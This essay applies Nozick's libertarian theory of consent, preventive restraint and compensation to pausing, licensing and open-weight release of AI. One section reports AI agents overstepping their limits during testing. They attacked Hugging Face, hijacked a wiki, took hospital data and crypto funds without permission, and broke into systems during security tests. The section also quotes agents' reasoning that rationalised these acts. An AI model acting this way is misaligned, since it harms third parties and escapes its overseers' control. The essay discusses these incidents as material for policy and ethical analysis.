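A developer can't ask eight billion people individually for their consent, but it might claim that reasonable people would give it. Doctors rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) uses explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent to judge the legitimacy of AI governance under five social contract theories, including Locke's and Nozick's.

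Nozick gave hypothetical consent little weight against a real refusal. On page 293 he considered institutions that limit people's rights and could have arisen with everyone's consent, but didn't. He thought we must regard such an institution as unjust if an actual person would not consent to it, unless it could have arisen justly in some other way.

Unlike the unconscious patient, members of the public can say whether they consent, and their answers differ. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of human extinction, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström didn't give a figure for the risk he would accept himself, but said it was far below the current risk, which he put well above 10%.

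Even Aaronson's limit applies to AI development as a whole, so it would not allow each company to take a 2% risk with each model.

### Can a majority consent for everyone?

Häggström doesn't think every individual should have a veto. If each person could stop any project that affected him, large engineering projects would become impossible, along with the progress that has made people richer. But without a veto, some people must live with risks they never accepted. He concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit decisions on this scale, and calls for democratic consent instead. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw no such elections. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) also argues that people affected by decisions about AI have no meaningful influence over them.

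Nozick avoids giving everyone a veto by allowing compensation instead when asking people first would cost too much, but this doesn't help with a catastrophe that nobody could compensate for. He also wouldn't accept a majority vote as a substitute for the consent of the people who were outvoted. In his "Tale of the Slave" (pp. 290–292), a brutal master gradually becomes kinder and eventually lets 10,000 of his slaves decide everything by voting, including how much of each slave's earnings to take and which activities to forbid. One slave has no vote. Later the others agree to count his vote if they are tied, and finally they count it along with their own. Nozick asks which of these changes made it no longer the tale of a slave.

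If 51% of American voters approved a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone, the other 49% would not, in Nozick's view, have given up any rights. About 96% of the people at risk live outside the United States and would have had no vote. A protective agency could accept the risk for its clients if they had signed contracts giving it this power. It might then bargain with developers over safety tests and payments, as a union bargains over wages. But it could speak only for its clients, and no existing government has such a contract with all its citizens.

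Under Klosko's theory, a scheme that already provides something indispensable, such as national defence, may also require people to support less important goods, provided that the whole package is fair and worth the burdens it imposes. A government could therefore ask its citizens to bear some risk for the sake of AI, whereas a company that only sells AI could not. The government could not ask this of foreigners, who don't receive its protection.

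Nozick's view seems to leave people with no way to decide about a risk they all share. But if a majority can't accept the risk for everyone else, the heads of a few companies, who currently make the decision, certainly can't. A vote would at least give many of the people in danger a chance to hear the evidence and say no, so it is better than leaving the choice to the companies, even if the losers have not consented.

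## May a developer be restrained before doing any wrong?

Most of the people AI endangers have not consented to the risk, and some of them want governments to stop developers before anything goes wrong. Nozick used the term "preventive restraint" for all restrictions on individuals "to lessen the risk that they will violate others' rights" (ch. 6, p. 142). His examples include gun control laws, orders to report to an official once a week, and locking someone up because he seems much more likely than most people to commit a crime. A pause on training AI models would also qualify if its purpose was to stop developers from hurting people.

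Nozick's case for the state depends on stopping acts that may turn out to be harmless, so he could not hold that stopping them is always unjust. A man who identifies a robber by reading tea leaves may have found the right one, but the dominant protective agency still forbids him to punish anyone, because he could be wrong. Nozick thought that every legal system that bans private punishment relies on preventive grounds of this sort, although he conceded in an endnote that someone might find a different reason for the ban.

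Nozick nevertheless left "little, if any, scope" for legitimate preventive restraint (p. 144). People may not restrain someone merely because he might later decide to do wrong. Even when they may restrain him, they must compensate him for the disadvantage this causes.

To show what this could cost, Nozick imagined a detention centre for people the public predicts will be highly dangerous. They haven't done anything wrong yet, so the centre would need resort hotels and recreational facilities behind its fence. If people started trying to get sent there, the public would know it was paying more than enough. Nozick wondered whether luxury could make up for having to live among so many other dangerous people.

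If a place in the resort cost $200,000 a year and a town detained 20 people to stop one murderer, the town would pay $4 million a year. Nozick wanted supporters of preventive detention to consider this cost, which he expected to discourage the public from detaining people lightly; he was not proposing that resorts be built. A pause on AI would detain no one, but it could cost developers billions of dollars, and how much of that the public would owe them depends on the principle of compensation.

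### A growing army and a countdown

Nozick used the example of war to distinguish dangers that people may act against in advance from those they may not (p. 126). On the usual view, a country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack as soon as its army is ready, but not just because the neighbour is getting stronger and might well attack one day.

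Nozick showed that a difference in probability can't fully explain why a country may strike first to stop an imminent attack but not to stop a neighbour's army from growing. Suppose experts give the growing neighbour a 20% chance of attacking within ten years. Now suppose instead that the neighbour will use a new weapon next week, that the weapon has a 20% chance of working, and that the countdown has begun. The threatened country may strike first only in the second case, though its chance of suffering an attack is the same in both.

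Once the countdown is running, the harm can occur without another decision by the neighbour's leaders. But a growing army hurts nobody unless they later choose to use it, and they may choose not to.

From this Nozick drew the principle that an act is not wrong, and so nobody may prohibit it, if it is harmless "without a further major decision to commit wrong" (p. 127). To apply the principle, we imagine that the person could never bring himself to make that further decision, and ask whether his act would still be dangerous. The only exception is an act that he plans as a step towards the wrong. A man may buy rope even if owning it makes him more likely to tie somebody up, but not if he is buying it for a kidnapping he has planned.

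Nozick also described stricter versions, under which people may prohibit only the last wrong decision, or only going past the last clear point at which it can be reversed. He didn't choose among them. He wanted to explain why an agency that may stop unreliable punishers may not also stop people from joining a rival agency, and every version explains this.

Waiting can be dangerous, because by the time a rival decides to attack, its neighbours may be too weak to resist. Nozick replied that it is "not absurd" to make the neighbours wait if the rival has good reasons for growing and has not committed itself to any later wrong (p. 128). This principle is uncomfortable when applied to AI. A company that is buying up most of the world's advanced chips may soon be too powerful for anyone to control. Yet nobody may stop the purchases out of fear of what its executives could decide later, because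 the company might use the chips only to forecast the weather.

### When models act before anyone releases them

The principle protects training a powerful model only if no harm can happen before its release. If a company trains a model and locks it away, it hurts nobody, so training resembles building an army and only releasing the model resembles using one. But in 2026, models did real harm while people were still testing them.

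In July, agents that OpenAI was testing launched cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had not intended the attacks and that the agents were running without the kind of safeguards it puts on its public products, according to Fortune (2026). The agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible. Nolan (2026) reports that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

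OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

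Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models stuck to the exercises, hid nothing, and were unlikely to gain such access in ordinary use. However, when researchers edited one record to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it.

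Other cases were much milder. Another Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who still objected that such cases involve grieving families. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases that included government websites and calls their real-world impact "minimal".

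The frequency of such behaviour depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents as serious as the four, a rate of about one in 120 million. But when the UK government's AI Security Institute set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge, the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The 481 million records, by contrast, include many tests unrelated to hacking.

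Developers could have foreseen this. In February 2026 Anthropic had already assessed the risk of harmful actions by its own models as low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Since the summer, every developer has known what can happen when a capable model gets a hacking task, an internet connection and no safeguards. Anyone who runs such a test again starts something like Nozick's countdown, because harm can follow without anyone at the company making another wrong decision.

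This is a better argument for restricting dangerous tests than for banning training. If a developer keeps its model on machines that really are cut off from everyone else, the training stays harmless until somebody decides otherwise. But the four Anthropic incidents began with a mistake, not a decision to do wrong, so the principle doesn't protect a developer whose precautions are likely to fail by accident. A rule that applied only to developers would not have covered the British test, which a government ran.

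The incidents did far less damage than the catastrophes that worry people most would do. They show that models can cross boundaries before release, but we can't infer from them how likely a future model is to kill anyone, so Nozick's missing threshold is still a problem.

### Whose decision is it when an AI agent breaks in?

A developer might argue that its model made the later decision, so the company is no more to blame than a landlord whose tenant turns out to be a burglar. Some evidence makes this sound plausible. Forlini reports that the agent that took the hospital data questioned several times in its written reasoning whether its actions were "ethical" before going ahead. In the cryptocurrency case, the agent reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". Anthropic describes some misaligned models as pursuing their "own motivation against a user's instructions".

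Written reasoning of this kind doesn't prove that a model can make a decision in the morally relevant sense. Nozick thought preventive restraint might seem legitimate for people whom we view "merely as mechanisms now set into operation" (p. 143), because they have no real choice left to make. We normally view software this way, though it is insulting to view a person like that. If this is the right view of AI, a running agent is like the weapon on its countdown, and its developer has already done everything needed for the harm to occur.

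If a model does make real decisions, that gives its developer only a limited defense against restraint. Nozick mainly wanted to protect a person from being restrained because of wrong decisions that he himself has not yet made. Once an agent is running unsupervised, its developer may have no decisions left to make. Nozick also noted that an attack can be something a commander did even though it depended on soldiers obeying orders. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI did not order its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it shows that another agent's choice does not always break the connection between a person's action and the harm that follows.

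Blaming the model would not clear the developer either. Nozick denied that one person's responsibility for a wrong reduces another's. "Responsibility is not a bucket", he wrote (p. 130). If two men murder a third together, each may receive the full punishment.

The comparison with parents favors developers most. Some children grow up to be murderers, but nobody may forbid a couple to have children for that reason. If AI systems were persons, developers might deserve similar freedom. But developers, unlike parents, can examine a model before they let it do anything, and can use test results to choose its character. Even parents would have a duty to keep their son away from strangers if they knew he had attacked strangers on 9 of his last 43 outings.

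### Releasing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. When a developer publishes weights, much of the danger comes from what other people may do with them.

Nozick's principle, as he first stated it, protects acts that are harmless in themselves and "merely facilitate others' wrongdoing". His example was publishing the plans of banks' alarm systems (p. 127). By this reasoning, nobody may stop a developer from publishing a model's weights just because a terrorist might use them.

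On page 142, Nozick returns to bank alarms and says that laws against publishing their plans are not preventive restraint. His definition covers only restrictions on people who might themselves violate rights, and the person who publishes the plans is not the one who will rob the bank. This does not mean that he approved of such laws. Gun control does count as preventive restraint, because it restricts the people who might shoot. A law against running a dangerous AI model resembles gun control, while a law against publishing its weights resembles the law about alarm plans, so Nozick's strict conditions for preventive restraint apply directly only to the law against running the model.

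Matthew Petti reports in the libertarian magazine Reason that the Trump administration considered a law of the first type after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open model in July 2026. The law would have banned American companies from running Chinese models. If the reason was that some companies might misuse the models, Nozick's principle rules out such a ban, because it would restrain every company for wrongs that hardly any would decide to commit. Petti sees the campaign against open models as an attack on the freedom to choose.

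Amodei denied that he had pushed for the ban, but wrote that open models may be riskier because it is very hard to monitor their use and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He wanted mandatory safety testing before any model is released. A company that keeps its weights can still step in when customers misuse the model. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had blocked every malicious activity it identified in one investigation of misuse. Once a company publishes its weights, it can no longer do this, so its last chance to prevent harm is before the release.

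Under the principle as Nozick first stated it, however, losing the last chance to prevent a wrong does not count as committing one. The principle protects the publisher until the terrorist decides to act, and by then it will be too late to recall the weights.

This seems too generous, and Nozick may have noticed. He left open whether people may prohibit acts that could have no purpose except to help wrongdoers, though he added that one can always imagine an eccentric with an innocent reason. The weights of a general model have many innocent uses, so this exception would not cover publishing them. It might cover publishing a model retrained only to design deadly viruses. On page 128 Nozick also restated his principle so that it protects people only from restraint based on wrong decisions "the agent himself" might make later. This wording removes publishers' special protection, but showing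 that they are doing wrong still requires a separate argument.

Weights also differ from alarm plans because plans do nothing until a robber uses them, while a model may break into a computer when its user has only asked for help with a spreadsheet. Nozick had no reason to consider this difference. If such a break-in is likely enough, the release is dangerous even if no person decides to do wrong, and people may stop it for the same reason they may stop a dangerous test. Nozick's theory therefore gives a stronger reason to restrict open models that misbehave by themselves than those that criminals might misuse, even though more Americans told Quinnipiac that they were worried about misuse.

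### Publishing dangerous research

A research paper can't act by itself. Instructions for making a virus spread faster, or for removing a model's safeguards, hurt nobody until a reader decides to use them. Dangerous research is therefore more like the alarm plans than model weights are, and the first version of Nozick's principle protects it, regardless of free speech law.

The protection has limits, since Nozick denied that someone who persuades another person to commit a crime is innocent just because that person could have refused. If a scientist publishes a recipe for a virus to get his readers to release it, and one of them does, people may punish the scientist too. A scientist who publishes the same recipe to help others develop a vaccine is not trying to get anyone to attack. This distinction depends heavily on motives, which are hard to prove, and the recipe is equally useful to a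 murderer in both cases.

Researchers can withhold dangerous details without a law requiring it. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A follower of Nozick could praise this without thinking that a government may demand the same of everyone. But the organisations would have had stronger grounds to object to publication than a bank would have against an engineer who worked out its alarm system by himself. Anthropic learned of some of these weaknesses because its models used them without permission, and someone who learns about a system by breaking into it has a poor claim to publish what he found.

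### How many harmless companies would a forecast stop?

Suppose one of 1,000 AI companies will someday decide to use its models to seize power, and a regulator has a test that catches 90% of such companies and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The regulator would stop about 100 harmless companies and still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the dangerous one. If ten of the 1,000 were dangerous, the test would on average catch nine of them and stop 99 harmless companies, or 11 for each dangerous one caught. The true error rates would probably be worse, because nobody has watched an AI company seize power, so nobody can check whether the test works.

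The objection that a restriction would stop many harmless companies is weaker when the danger comes from what the companies are already doing. If 100 companies each run an experiment with a 1% chance of disaster, stopping them all will prevent one disaster on average and 99 experiments that would have ended well. But all 100 were taking the same risk with other people's lives, so the regulator has not mistaken 99 innocent companies for guilty ones. Nozick thought a country could defend itself against a neighbour spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of a war (p. 126), even though the wheel would be harmless on 39 spins out of 40.

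Some developers have already crossed people's boundaries, but restraining them for what they might do next is still preventive. Nozick treated detaining a man on a prediction of future crimes as preventive even when his earlier crimes were part of the evidence (p. 142). Hugging Face can demand compensation from OpenAI for the July attack. The attack is also evidence about how OpenAI runs its tests, and may justify stopping similar ones, but it doesn't entitle anyone to stop whatever the company does next.

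Restraining a developer is also easier to justify than detaining a person, because a developer is a company. Detaining a person because of a forecast treats him as if he could not choose to behave well. A company has no such dignity to offend, and inspectors can monitor its computers without confining anyone who works there. But companies belong to people, and a ban on training stops those people from using their own property. If a group has no rights beyond those of its members, as Nozick held, its members also keep their rights when they form a company.

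Companies are harder to trust than individuals in one respect, because a new owner or chief executive can reverse a promise. But a company can also bind itself more firmly than most people can. Nozick asks whether an act would be harmless if the person doing it were "fixed unalterably" against the later wrong. A developer could come close to this if it gave an independent body control over the computers that store its model, so that no executive could release the model alone. Other people would then have little reason to restrain the developer for fear of what it might decide, though they could still object if its tests were likely to cause an accident.

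## Are developers owed compensation if AI development is paused?

Nobody can tell in advance which epileptic drivers will never have an accident. Nozick asked why one who would have driven safely but is banned from driving should bear "the full burden of our inability" to identify him (p. 79). In a society that depends on cars, he will need taxis or a chauffeur, and Nozick thought the people the ban makes safer should help pay for them.

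AI developers could make the same complaint about a pause. Nobody knows which of them, if any, would have caused a disaster, and the pause makes everyone else safer at their expense.

But Nozick thought people could sometimes stop others from doing something risky without compensating them. If a man wants to play Russian roulette on someone else, his intended victim may stop him and owes him nothing. In another of Nozick's examples, people who live near a factory may forbid the manufacturer from using an efficient but very risky process without making up his lost profits. A frontier developer looks more like this manufacturer than like the epileptic, so its claim to compensation depends on how the two cases differ.

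### From normal activities to disadvantage

Nozick's first answer was that almost everyone drives and driving plays an important part in people's lives. If people forbid someone a normal activity because he does it more dangerously than others, they must compensate him. Hardly anyone plays Russian roulette on strangers or uses the manufacturer's process, so banning them requires no compensation. By this test, a pause on frontier training wouldn't require compensation either, because only a few companies train frontier models.

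The test fails because every act has more than one description. Nozick pointed out that Russian roulette is also a way of "having fun", and the risky process a way of "earning a living", both of which almost everyone does (p. 82). A developer could describe training a frontier model as writing software, and critics could describe it as creating something that people may be unable to control. Both descriptions are true, and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

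Nozick therefore considered how the ban affects the person rather than the kind of act it forbids. If the manufacturer has no other way to earn a living, the ban leaves him worse off than people normally are, and perhaps he should be compensated. If he loses only his most profitable option, he is no worse off than other people, so nobody owes him anything. Under this principle of compensation, people who make themselves safer by forbidding acts that only might harm others must compensate those they restrict for any disadvantage the ban causes.

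The payment may be less than the person's full loss. Suppose a driving ban costs an epileptic $3,000 a year in taxi fares and $5,000 a year in prizes he used to win at amateur races. Getting around is part of a normal life, but winning races isn't, so the people who imposed the ban owe him only the $3,000 in fares. By contrast, someone who wrecked his car would owe him full compensation.

In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield concludes that disadvantage must be measured objectively, regardless of how much a particular person cares about what he has lost. He imagines an independent who loves the thrill of hunting down people who have wronged him. The dominant protective agency can stop him and offer him its own protection at a price he can afford, but it doesn't have to compensate him for the lost thrill. Similarly, a researcher who finds the meaning of her life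 in building frontier models would receive no compensation for losing that meaning.

Nozick expected the principle to prevent bans that do more harm than good. If a ban would benefit people less than it disadvantaged those it restricted, its supporters would not be willing to pay the compensation, so they would not impose it. But this works only for losses that count as disadvantages. Suppose a pause gives the public $1 billion worth of safety and costs developers $8 billion in profits, but leaves none of them worse off than people normally are. The public owes developers no compensation, so it has no financial reason to reject the pause, even though it costs eight times what it is worth. The developers' only protection is that the danger must be serious enough to justify a ban, and Nozick never found a way to say how serious that is.

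Nozick admitted that he had no theory of disadvantage and that he was "not completely comfortable" relying on a principle he hadn't fully worked out (p. 87). He still thought something like it must be right. That is plausible for the epileptic, but the principle gives much less guidance about a company.

### What may a developer charge for stopping?

The public could also offer developers money to stop. Suppose a two-year pause is worth $50 billion to the public and would cost one developer $16 billion. If they bargained freely, they might settle on any price in between. Nozick left the price of ordinary trades to the parties, but on his view of paying people to stop risky activities, the developer should get no more than its loss, and possibly much less.

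Nozick's reason is that such a deal is unproductive, meaning that it leaves the buyer no better off than if the seller had never existed. A woman who buys bread is better off because the baker exists, but if she pays a racketeer not to burn down her shop, she gets only what she would have had without him. The same is true if she pays a developer not to endanger her, even though the developer means her no harm. So when the public forbids the developer to continue, the developer's loss doesn't include the $50 billion it could have demanded for stopping.

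A developer's claim to compensation also depends on its motives. A company that announced a dangerous training run only in the hope of a buyout would have no claim, like anyone who plans a nuisance just to be paid to drop it. As Handfield reads Nozick, someone who sincerely wants to do something risky may still have a claim to compensation for disadvantage. Most developers would be in this position, since they want to build their models.

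How much a developer must be paid also depends on why people want the pause. On page 84 Nozick described a neighbour who plans to put up a hideous building on his own land. If he really wants to build it, he may charge whatever he can get for dropping the plan, because the building would cross nobody's boundary. People who want to pause AI to protect their jobs are like those who would have to look at the building. They may not forbid the training, and if they want to buy a pause, the developer may hold out for the full $50 billion. If the danger justifies a ban, people who fear that a model will kill them need to compensate the developer only for the disadvantage the ban causes.

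Many supporters of a slowdown have both kinds of reason. Amodei, for example, lists serious economic disruption as a risk of AI alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. On Nozick's view, a government could force developers to pause only if the last three risks were enough on their own to justify it.

### What the proposals would stop

Most of the recent proposals would restrict AI development without halting it completely. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published one of the strictest. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. It did not mention compensation.

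In 2026 the debate turned to "pacing the frontier". An open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the phrase to mean controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a certain capability level. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter and wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". The introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* says the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

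Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to study and correct their models.

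Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in his November sequel he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The sequel proposed legislation based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

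None of the three steps or five principles involves paying developers. Under Nozick's theory, companies that slow down voluntarily are owed no compensation because they have consented. But Amodei also wants governments to require other companies to accept evaluators, and those companies might have a claim to compensation if the rule disadvantaged them.

A joint slowdown would benefit some developers even without compensation. Amodei argues that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", because their rivals would have to slow down too. The leading company would benefit most. A company that hoped to overtake it would lose that chance, but would have no claim under the principle of compensation, because most people never get the chance to lead an industry.

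### Who would have a claim?

Suppose a government forbids everyone to train more capable models for two years but leaves existing models on sale, and the danger is serious enough to justify the ban. Under the principle of compensation, the results then differ greatly among the people who lose by the ban.

A large company might expect to earn $20 billion a year with new models and $12 billion a year without them. It would lose $16 billion over a two-year pause but still have a very profitable business, so the public would owe it nothing. Anthropic probably couldn't expect much either. Karpf reports that when Amodei published his essay, the company had just had two profitable quarters and was boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. Losing the chance to win more of that market is not a disadvantage in Nozick's sense.

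A pause might still bankrupt a company that had borrowed heavily to buy computing power, but only the people behind it could have a claim. A shareholder who loses $10,000 of a $200,000 retirement fund is still about as well placed as people normally are, but someone who had put everything she owned into the company might not be.

A pause would do more harm to a start-up with only one product. Suppose investors have put $50 million into the company, and it closes because the pause forbids it to finish the model it was going to sell. Its founder can still get a job or start another software business, so she hasn't lost her only way to earn a living. At most she could ask for living expenses while she looks for work, perhaps $30,000 for six months.

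The founder would be right to find this harsh. Businesses often fail, so in one sense the pause leaves her no worse off than other founders, but the government closes her business by force, which competitors don't do. In his discussion of property, Nozick insisted that how people came to have what they have matters, not just how much they end up with. The principle of compensation is based on where people end up, so it treats a founder whose business the government closed much like one who ran out of customers.

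A researcher's claim to compensation depends on what else she can do. If she earned $600,000 a year training frontier models and can earn $150,000 as a programmer, she has lost her best option but is not disadvantaged. Suppose instead that she is nearly 60, has no other marketable skill and can find only a job that pays $35,000. If an ordinary living where she lives costs $60,000, she has a claim to $25,000 a year. Over a two-year pause, she would lose $1.13 million in salary and have a claim to $50,000.

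Nozick held that those who gain security from a ban should pay, which here means the public, not the researcher's employer. If 2,000 researchers had the same claim, compensating them would cost $50 million a year, or about 15 cents for each person in the United States. Nozick's minimal state does not tax anyone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so it would collect this money through its fees. People in other countries would also gain security, but an American agency would have no way to charge them.

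Most users would have no claim, because they could keep using the models they already have. If a stricter ban also covered those models, a blind man who relied on one to read his letters might have to hire someone instead. At $20 an hour for five hours a week, this would cost him $5,200 a year. He would be in much the same position as the epileptic who needs taxis.

Strictly speaking, the principle covers only people whose own actions the ban forbids. It would cover the blind man if the law forbade him from running the model, but not if the law only forbade a company from selling it to him. Since he loses the same thing either way, a follower of Nozick has good reason to support compensating him in both cases.

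Patients raise a much harder problem. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, some patients could die because of a two-year pause. The pause would not forbid them to do anything, and they have no right to the cure, so the principle would not entitle them to compensation.

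Extending the principle to patients would create the opposite problem. Nobody can compensate a woman for dying before her cure arrives. If a pause were permissible only when everyone it disadvantaged received compensation, one such patient could make it impermissible. A follower of Nozick must therefore either ignore the people who may lose the most or let them veto any pause. Exempting low-risk medical models would leave fewer patients in this position, but it wouldn't help those whose cure depended on the models the pause was meant to stop.

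### How American courts treat similar losses

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Since 1922 the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far, even if the owner keeps the property. Courts usually consider how much money the owner lost, what he could reasonably have expected when he invested, and what kind of action the government took.

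In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before a new law stopped him from building houses on them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must normally compensate the owner if it leaves land with no economic value, unless its existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. A paused AI developer would find it hard to rely on this case because it could still sell its old models and use its computers for other work. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking, and a two-year pause on AI would be shorter than that ban.

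A large developer would probably get little or nothing under either American law or Nozick's principle. But the two would treat individuals differently. American law protects property, so a rich man who can't build on his beach may have a claim, while a researcher who can no longer use her only marketable skill probably doesn't. Nozick's principle would compensate the researcher, but not the landowner if he was still as well placed as other people.

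### Can payment make a ban permissible?

Nozick raised an obvious objection to his own principle. If people have a right to forbid something, they need not pay for exercising it, and if they have no such right, they should stop forbidding it. He replied that this dilemma is "too short" (p. 83), because people may have a right to forbid something only on condition that they pay. The man in McCarthy's example has this kind of right, since he may take his neighbour's drug to save his own life but must pay for it afterwards.

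The reply shows that such rights can exist, but not that the public has one against developers. The philosopher Eric Mack, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick, explains where a right of this kind would apply. The dominant protective agency may suppress people who are reckless, but it has no complaint against those whose methods are about as safe as its own. It may also stop people who fall between these two groups if it compensates them for their disadvantages. Their methods are risky enough to give others some reason to stop them, but not enough to justify doing so without compensation. A general pause would treat all three groups of developers alike. A follower of Nozick would want to exempt the safe developers, and would think no compensation is owed to a company that kept running dangerous tests without safeguards.

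Barnett (1977), in *Whither anarchy?*, rejected the middle category. In a passage Warren quotes, he distinguished a price, which makes an exchange permissible because the seller agrees to it, from compensation, which only repairs a wrong already done. On this view, paying the researcher $25,000 a year does not entitle anyone to stop her work, just as paying a man's hospital bill does not entitle anyone to punch him.

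Mack objected to Warren that Barnett begs the question, since Nozick's point was that a ban with compensation does not violate rights. This is correct as far as it goes, but Nozick then needs a reason besides the payment to think that the ban is not a violation. If payment alone were enough, a rich enough public could forbid people to do anything. Most of the justification must come from the danger of the banned activity.

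Robert Paul Wolff, a left-wing anarchist, attacked Nozick from the other side in 1977. He thought Nozick's premises implied that nobody may cross another person's boundary without consent, however much compensation they pay. Wolff considered this conclusion crazy because it would leave everyone unable to "lift a finger". He argued that Nozick had therefore compromised, and could rely only on intuition to decide where to stop and how much people should pay.

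The figures for the researcher support Wolff's complaint. She receives $25,000 a year only because an ordinary living supposedly costs $60,000. She would receive nothing if we compared her with people in most of the world, where $35,000 is a good income, and might receive much more if we compared her with other scientists. A defender of Nozick could reply that the sums aren't always arbitrary, since courts estimate lost earnings every day and taxis have a market price. That helps with the epileptic, whose needs are clear, but it doesn't establish what the normal situation is for someone who used to train AI models.

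Warren thinks Wolff and Barnett slightly misread Nozick, who never said that payment can excuse any violation of rights. He still objects that the principle abandons side constraints. He notes that many believers in natural rights allow some exceptions. A doctor may treat an unconscious stranger who can't consent. Someone might cross a boundary to prevent an imminent catastrophe, or run across a corner of another person's land to escape an axe murderer. Warren has doubts about some of these, but he thinks Nozick goes much further by allowing force against people who only pose a risk and are not attacking anyone. If their rights can give way in such ordinary circumstances, those rights are no longer limits that only consent can remove. Warren adds that if nothing morally questionable had happened, it would be hard to see why Nozick requires compensation.

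A pause on AI does not fit these exceptions easily. Developers are conscious and can refuse. The axe murderer example seems more promising, because a pause is also meant to stop people from being killed. But the murderer is already chasing his victim, who only needs to cross a bit of land, while a pause would stop many companies for two years before anyone knew which, if any, were dangerous. Warren's view protects harmless developers better than Nozick's does, but it requires the public to wait until it can show that an attack has begun or that a catastrophe is imminent, which may be too late.

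Another difficulty is that a developer might refuse compensation, saying that no sum would make up for being stopped. Warren points out that, on Nozick's theory, an offer of fair compensation is enough even if the person rejects it. Roy Childs, another anarchist critic, joked that Nozick compensates people for the loss of their freedom by giving them the state. This is a little unfair, since according to Handfield, Nozick allowed independents to ask for money instead of the agency's services. But they could not choose to go on as before, and a developer whose work was paused would not have that choice either.

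The best way to make Nozick consistent is Mack's suggestion to Warren that Nozick may start from liability rules, which let others infringe a right without permission if they compensate its holder, and add stronger protection only where the situation requires it. If so, a pause violates no side constraint, because in this situation the developer had only a claim to compensation.

This defence permits far more than Nozick wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would also justify taxing people without their consent, as long as they received protection worth at least as much as they paid. By the same reasoning, a government might be allowed to seize a company's models and computers if it paid what they were worth and could not feasibly negotiate, which few libertarians would accept.

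The amount of compensation is also hard to explain on Mack's reading. If a developer's right to train models were a claim to compensation, the large company should receive the full $16 billion it lost. Under the principle of compensation it receives nothing, and on page 87 Nozick warned against treating these payments as ordinary compensation for crossing a boundary. It makes more sense to say that the company had no right to impose such a serious risk, so stopping it takes away nothing that belonged to it. The researcher had no such right either. The case for paying her is that the public stopped her without knowing whether her work would ever have hurt anyone, and it would be unfair to make her bear so much of the burden of that uncertainty.

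## Why do libertarians object to licensing AI models before release?

A pause stops developers for a limited time, but licensing permanently requires everyone to get an authority's approval before releasing a model. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a rule that advanced models must be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States.

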